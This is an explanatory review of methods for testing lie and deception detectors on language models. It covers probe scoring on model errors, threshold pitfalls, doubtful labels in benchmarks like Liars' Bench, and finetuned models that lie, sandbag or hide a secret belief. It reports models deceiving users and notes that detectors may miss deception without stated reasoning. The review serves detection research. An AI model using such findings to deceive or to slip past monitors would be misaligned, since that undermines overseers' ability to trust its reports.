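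Mistakes without a pattern seem to do less harm. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) trained a probe to predict which option a model would choose, using activations from early in the model's reasoning. The model was right in 87.7% of its readable answers, so most of the labels happened to be correct. On 155 answers the model got wrong, the probe picked the correct option 69.7% of the time and the model's own choice only 17.4%. Many of these errors may have been slips, since the model often gave different answers to the same question on different attempts. A misconception would appear in the labels the same way each time, so the probe could learn it.

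Automatic marking can introduce errors of this kind without any human misconception. Villuri and colleagues first marked written conclusions by looking for shared keywords, which depends partly on the surface of the text. This method marked 15.7% of the conclusions as correct, compared with 5.5% under strict marking by two stronger language models. Probes trained on the keyword labels had a transfer AUROC of 0.856, which looked like evidence of hidden knowledge, but the ten visible features of the text reached 0.870 with the same labels. Testing on new questions did not reveal the problem because their labels had the same flaw.

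## How to test a truth detector

Suppose a model answers 1,000 yes/no questions and gets 900 right. A probe that repeats the model's answers also scores 90% overall, but it is wrong on all 100 questions where a user would need it. Researchers therefore need to score a detector on the questions the model gets wrong, and report that score separately.

### Scores on right and wrong answers

The score on the errors isn't enough by itself either, as four imaginary detectors show.

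| Detector | Accuracy on the model's 900 right answers | Accuracy on its 100 wrong answers | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats the model's answer | 100% | 0% | 90% |
| Reverses the model's answer | 0% | 100% | 10% |
| Guesses at random | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Imperfect truth probe | 88% | 60% | 85.2% |

Only the truth probe beats guessing in both groups, but a researcher who chose by overall accuracy would pick the echo. Replacing the model's answers with the truth probe's would lower accuracy from 90% to 85.2%, so the probe is more useful as a warning. It disagrees with 108 of the model's right answers and 60 of its wrong ones, so 36% of the answers it flags are wrong, compared with 10% of all answers.

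A hundred errors is also a small sample. If the probe is right on 60 of them, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 50% to 70%, which barely excludes guessing. Jayabahu recommends reporting the uncertainty of every probe score.

### Truth probes and deception probes

The right test depends on what a probe's training labels mean. A truth probe learns from statements labelled true or false. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) gave a model the same factual sentences after telling it to act as an honest person and after telling it to act as a dishonest one. They instead labelled each example by which instruction the model had received.

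*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) explains how this method keeps the sentence's truth from affecting the comparison. The researcher inserts the sentence as the model's reply and discards the activations for its last five tokens. For example, the probe might read the activations at "The blue whale is the", before the word that makes the sentence true or false.

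A test designed for truth probes can make a working deception probe look broken, and vice versa. A perfect deception probe would not flag an honest mistake, such as a model saying that Sydney is the capital of Australia because it believes so. A perfect truth probe would not flag a misleading reply made up entirely of true statements.

An instruction to deceive also doesn't guarantee a lie. Let *d*_honest be the share of replies in which the model lies under the honest instruction, and *d*_deceptive the share under the dishonest one. With equal numbers of both, Jayabahu shows that the instruction label matches what the model did at the rate

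½[(1 − *d*_honest) + *d*_deceptive]

For example, if the model lies 2% of the time under the honest instruction and 60% of the time under the dishonest one, the instruction correctly labels whether the model lied in ½(0.98 + 0.60) = 79% of cases and mislabels the other 21%.

Jayabahu trained such probes in the secret-bit game and tested whether they could detect when a model with a dishonest instruction had lied. Only two of the five test sets contained enough of both lies and truthful answers to score, and the AUROCs on those were 0.607 and 0.080. In another check, Jayabahu inserted replies that gave no value for the bit and so were neither true nor false. The probes still identified which instruction the model had received. A high score at separating instructions is therefore weak evidence that a probe detects lies.

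Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe transferred well to some realistic cases, with AUROCs of at least 0.96 on tasks such as concealing insider trading. But it also flagged honest replies. In an example from Natarajan and colleagues, a model plays a Boeing spokesperson told to protect the company's reputation, and a customer asks whether Boeing knew about software problems with the 737 MAX before the crashes. The default probe flagged a truthful reply as deceptive, while a probe trained with instructions about outright lies classified it correctly. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the default probe may respond to a truthful answer where the role calls for a lie.

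### How much the training prompt matters

To find out which choices affect a deception probe most, Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B with different instructions, training facts, layers and sets of tokens. They then repeated the analysis on a larger model. The table gives the share of the variation in AUROC that each choice explained.

| Choice | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.3 70B |
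|---|---|---|
| Pair of instructions | 70.6% | 71.0% |
| Layer | 2.7% | 5.8% |
| Training facts | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| Tokens the probe reads | 0.6% | 0.3% |

They conclude that these probes detect an intention to deceive rather than the content of a statement. The figures fit that conclusion but also depend on how widely each choice varied. On Gemma, for instance, the analysis covered only three layers. Changing the instructions also changes what the two labels mean, so a large effect is not surprising.

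Natarajan and colleagues then wrote instructions for 16 kinds of deception, such as bluffing, concealment and partial truth. Across ten datasets, the default probe averaged an AUROC of 0.689. The best single probe, which they chose using a small validation set, averaged 0.721. Picking the best of the targeted probes for each dataset raised the average to 0.797.

The last figure is an upper limit because the researchers used the test's own results to choose the probe. As a check, they chose the best probe on half of each dataset and tested it on the other half, where it came first again 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance. Matching a probe to a known kind of deception therefore seems to help, but someone looking for unknown errors wouldn't know which probe to choose.

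The prompt can determine the conclusion of a comparison between models. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026), a single-author preprint, examines probes meant to detect whether a model recognises that it is being evaluated. They use the same difference-in-means method, though they are not truth probes. Noël wrote six introductions that announce a test and six that describe ordinary use, then paired each of the first six with each of the second, keeping the task texts identical across all 36 pairs.

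Across four Qwen2.5 models, the correlation between probe score and model size ranged from −0.988 to +0.939, depending on the pair of introductions used. A researcher using only one pair could have reported either that awareness of testing rises with size or that it falls. Four models is a very small sample, but both positive and negative correlations also appeared in two other model families.

The directions differed too. Two directions from the same introductions but different task texts had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, while directions from different introductions averaged 0.37. Adding task texts would therefore do little to make the comparison more reliable. Noël estimates that a reliable comparison would take about nine pairs of introductions, assuming the models differ as much as published scores suggest.

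Jayabahu recommends reporting frozen and refitted probes together, which addresses part of this problem. In the experiment with 15 wordings of an instruction to deceive, two wordings led the same model to lie to rivals at almost equal rates, 80.3% and 80.5%, but probes refitted for each wording scored 0.998 and 0.080. Over 12 pairs of wordings with similar rates of lying, the refitted scores differed by a median of 0.335. For the frozen probe, the median difference was 0.025 over the ten pairs with scores for both. A large gap between frozen and refitted scores is a sign that the probe may have changed more than the model did. It doesn't show which probe is right, since a frozen probe can also fail on a new task.

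### New kinds of error

Testing a probe on new questions is not enough if they contain the same kind of error as its training data. Natarajan and colleagues' default probe averaged an AUROC of 0.689 on ten datasets, none of which it had been trained on. When they trained a separate probe on 80% of each dataset and tested it on the remaining 20%, the AUROC was at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. These scores show that something in the activations separates the two classes in those nine datasets, but in each case it might be a feature of the particular scenario.

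A better test leaves whole kinds of error out of the training data. For the quirky models, a researcher could train a probe on errors about cities and book authors, then test it on errors about product reviews. Jayabahu recommends including labelled deceptive examples in the training data when they exist, because honest examples alone leave the probe's target ambiguous. A researcher can follow both recommendations as long as the test errors follow a different rule from the training errors, since otherwise the probe may succeed by recognising the rule.

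### What a probe has to beat

A model's output probabilities are the obvious baseline for a probe. Without this comparison, a researcher may credit the probe with finding hidden information that was already available in the output, as Villuri and colleagues' logic task showed.

Another alternative that takes little compute is to ask the model about its own reply. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) tests detectors on Qwen models that censor their answers, and finds that asking the same model to classify its reply is a strong baseline. Probes were also effective and took less compute. How well self-report works depends on the model. When Cooney asked Llama 3.3 70B about four hidden behaviours that it had never learned, it answered that it had them on 17.5% to 20% of the questions. Two Qwen models did so on at most 2.5%.

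Random probes show how much of a score comes from the scoring procedure. Noël tested this on one published set of evaluation-awareness probes by randomly swapping the labels within pairs of training prompts, which removed the information the probes were supposed to capture. The resulting probes still reached 70% to 116% of the published scores.

One reason is that the score was the largest distance above or below 0.5 at any layer. If a meaningless direction scores between 0.42 and 0.58 across 30 layers, its final score is 0.08 instead of 0. A fair comparison therefore uses a random probe whose layer and sign are chosen in the same way.

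The wording of the examples in a dataset may also reveal their labels. In the data Noël examined, a classifier that only counted words separated test prompts from ordinary requests with an AUROC of 0.993. The two groups came from different sources, and words such as "choices" were more common in one group. A similar classifier would show whether the true and false statements in a truth dataset differ in style.

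### Answer symbols and constant answers

If "A" always means that a statement is true, a probe can succeed by detecting that the model is about to write "A". Jayabahu recommends varying the symbols independently of the answers, as in the secret-bit game. At the final layer of the Mistral model, one probe predicted the letter required by the game's rules with an AUROC of 0.975, and another recovered the secret bit perfectly. Both were available, so if the letters had been fixed, a probe trained on honest answers could have used either.

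A model's error rate can also mislead, as it did for the two models that gave every rival the same answer. Jayabahu therefore recommends calculating the rate separately for each true answer. A model that always answers "1" would then have an error rate of 0% when the bit is 1 and 100% when it is 0.

Jayabahu recommends using a token's role in the chat format to choose where a probe reads the activations. Chat models mark the start of a reply with different numbers of tokens, so the third token from the end of a prompt may have different functions in Llama and Gemma.

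### Layers, thresholds and false alarms

A researcher can use honest examples to choose a layer, as Mallen and colleagues did, or use errors kept out of the test. Trying every layer on the test errors and reporting the best one inflates the score. Using the test errors to set the threshold above which a probe flags a reply also inflates it.

A small change in how a researcher sets the threshold can greatly change how many deceptive replies a probe catches. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that their probe caught 96% of deceptive replies on a role-playing dataset while flagging 1% of ordinary replies. They described averaging the token scores in each ordinary reply and setting the threshold so that 1% of the averages exceeded it. Cooney found that the released code instead pooled the token scores from all the replies and set the threshold so that 1% of those scores exceeded it. The two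 methods can give different thresholds because a long reply adds many token scores to the pool but has only one average. With the threshold set as described, the probe caught 73.2% of the deceptive replies.

A detector that ranks replies well may still be of little use if its threshold doesn't work in a new setting. Cooney set the thresholds of three detectors so that they flagged 1% of ordinary replies, then compared their balanced accuracy on models prompted to lie and on the 13 models trained to hide a belief. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies a detector flags and the share of honest replies it doesn't flag, so guessing scores 0.5.

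| Detector | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Probe on the model's answer to "did you lie?" | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Yes/no probabilities for 50 unrelated questions | 0.93 | 0.62 | 0.85 | 0.50 |

On the trained models, the first probe still ranked lies above honest replies fairly often, but its threshold separated them barely better than guessing. Reporting only the AUROC would have hidden the threshold's failure.

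A detector with a low false alarm rate can still raise many false alarms when most replies are honest. Among 100,000 replies with 100 lies, a detector that catches 73% of the lies and flags 1% of the honest replies raises 73 correct alarms and 999 false ones. The rate may also be higher on other kinds of text. Natarajan and colleagues found that the default deception probe flagged many harmless pieces of fiction, so a rate measured on ordinary questions is a poor estimate of the rate for a model that writes stories.

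The acceptable number of false alarms depends on how the detector is used. Cooney distinguishes a weak hope, that detectors give auditors one useful clue among many, from a strong hope, that they support confident claims about a model's beliefs. One such claim would be that there is at least a 95% probability that a model does not believe it has a certain goal. A noisy detector could fulfill the weak hope but not the strong one.

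### Finding out what the test model believes

All these precautions depend on the labels being right. To label a false answer as a lie, a researcher has to know what the model believed when it gave it.

In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. They focus on strategic deception, in which a system tries to create a false belief in order to achieve something.

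Some apparent deception may only be a learned response. A dog that whines as if it needs the toilet, then plays in the garden, may just have learned that whining gets the door opened. Similarly, a model finetuned to give wrong answers to users named Alice may be responding to the name without trying to make anyone believe anything. To test for deception, a researcher has to change the circumstances. For example, a dog that models its owner's beliefs should change its approach when the owner is clearly sceptical.

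Role-play can also make it unclear whether a false answer is a lie. MASK, a benchmark for honesty, includes a scenario in which the model is a secret service agent whom the President asks about a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the false answer, but it also described the agent snapping to attention and keeping a steady voice. When Smith and colleagues asked it who would write prompts like those in MASK, it often guessed an AI safety researcher or an AI engineer. The model may have treated the scenario as a writing exercise, in which a false statement is not necessarily a lie.

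A prompt can also change the belief itself. Smith and colleagues told Gemini in the system prompt that it was Qwen, a different company's model, and found it very hard to get Gemini to give up that identity. In the MASK scenarios, by contrast, an invitation to stop role-playing almost always worked. Smith and colleagues conclude that the prompt probably changed what Gemini believed about itself, in which case its false claim to be Qwen would be honest.

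These doubts are harder to settle for language models than for animals. If we know that an animal is hungry, we can infer where it believes the food is by watching where it searches. Researchers are often unsure of both a language model's goals and its beliefs, and in a conversation they have only its words as evidence. Smith and colleagues see some promise in models that act through software tools, because a model's actions may contradict what it says. But such behaviour also has more possible explanations.

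Written reasoning can help with labelling in current models, since a stated intention to deceive leaves little doubt that the response is deceptive. But the test then covers only deception that the model states in its reasoning. A detector could do well by recognising signs of that reasoning and still miss a model that deceives without it.

### Liars' Bench

Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues (2025) built *Liars' Bench* to test lie detectors on a range of lies. They define a lie as a statement that the model believes to be false, so they don't need to prove that the model has a strategy. The labels still depend on what the model believes, and later work has raised doubts about several of the labels.

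| Type of lie | How it arises | Doubt about the label |
|---|---|---|
| Instructed deception | A prompt tells the model to deceive | The model may be role-playing |
| Convincing game | The model has to convince a user of a claim | The prompt may change the model's belief |
| Harm pressure | The user says that a correct answer will help cause harm | The answer key may be wrong |
| Soft trigger | Finetuning makes the model underperform when certain phrases appear | The model may only respond to the phrases |
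| Gender secret | Finetuning makes the model assume the user's gender and deny knowing it | The belief may be unstable |

Cooney reports that Kretschmar and colleagues tested Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe and the method that asks unrelated questions, and found that both had near-chance balanced accuracy in many settings. Results vary greatly with the type of lie. Natarajan and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.984 for the default deception probe on the convincing game.

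The harm-pressure lies show how wrong labels could affect such results. The questions come from a test of hazardous knowledge, and the benchmark counts a wrong answer under pressure as a lie if the model answers correctly under harmless wordings. Cooney used another model to check the answers marked as correct in the Llama 3.3 70B data. The check contradicted 34% of the labels on supposed lies and 13% of those on honest answers. The checking model can also make mistakes, but if every disputed label were wrong, a perfect detector would match only 66% of the lie labels and 87% of the honest ones, for a balanced accuracy of 76.5%.

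A wrong answer may also come from following an instruction. In an earlier version of this dataset, the prompt required a single-letter answer. Smith and colleagues found that Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it was deliberately trying to disrupt the user's plan. A model trying to deceive the user would be unlikely to reveal this.

For the gender secret, researchers can test for the belief in tasks that give the model no reason to hide it. Cooney asked models to translate sentences such as "I went to the bakery" into French, where the form of the verb can reveal the speaker's gender. The *Liars' Bench* model trained to believe that its user was male treated the user as male in 49% of these tests. Cooney's own versions, based on two newer Qwen models, acted on the trained belief in 60% and 78%. A model can often answer without using the belief, so even a model that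 holds it may not get a perfect score. Still, these figures leave some doubt about whether the models hold the belief.

### What trained test models can stand in for

One reason to train models to lie is that researchers have no confirmed examples of a capable model that lies strategically about its goals. When they train a model to lie, they at least know where the behaviour came from. They can also compare it with a model that behaves the same way because of a prompt.

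Cooney made this comparison for the gender secret. The probe on the answer to "did you lie?" had a balanced accuracy of 0.85 when a prompt supplied the secret, so its poor results on the finetuned models probably came from the finetuning. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe scored 0.50 even with the prompt, so it apparently could not detect this kind of lie even without finetuning.

The main objection is that finetuning can change what a model says without changing what it believes. Cooney surveyed seven families of openly available test models and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to lie about. The developers of one family, which underperforms on tests, wrote that their models "probably don't conceptualise themselves as sandbagging". Researchers who finetune on synthetic documents still have to test whether the model believes the implanted facts,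 as Slocum and colleagues did.

Verifying hidden beliefs also biases the test set, because researchers can confirm only the beliefs that some method reveals, which leaves out those that are hardest to detect. Cooney's checks, for example, favoured the detector that reads written reasoning. Cooney's models may also resemble prompted ones, because their training data came from a model whose prompt described the hidden behaviour. None of them was trained to evade the detectors.

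A quirky model can therefore stand in for a model that computes the truth but gives wrong answers according to a known rule. Cooney's models can stand in for one that reasons openly about a secret and then denies it. Neither is a good stand-in for a model that conceals its beliefs in every setting, including its written reasoning.

If a detector fails on a model whose belief researchers have verified, the failure is evidence against the detector. A failure on a model that only follows a learned response is harder to interpret. Smith and colleagues point out that such a response may have little in common internally with strategic deception, so a detector could miss it and still catch a model that lies on purpose. They also note that detectors trained on simple cases may generalise to strategic deception, but researchers currently have no way to confirm this.
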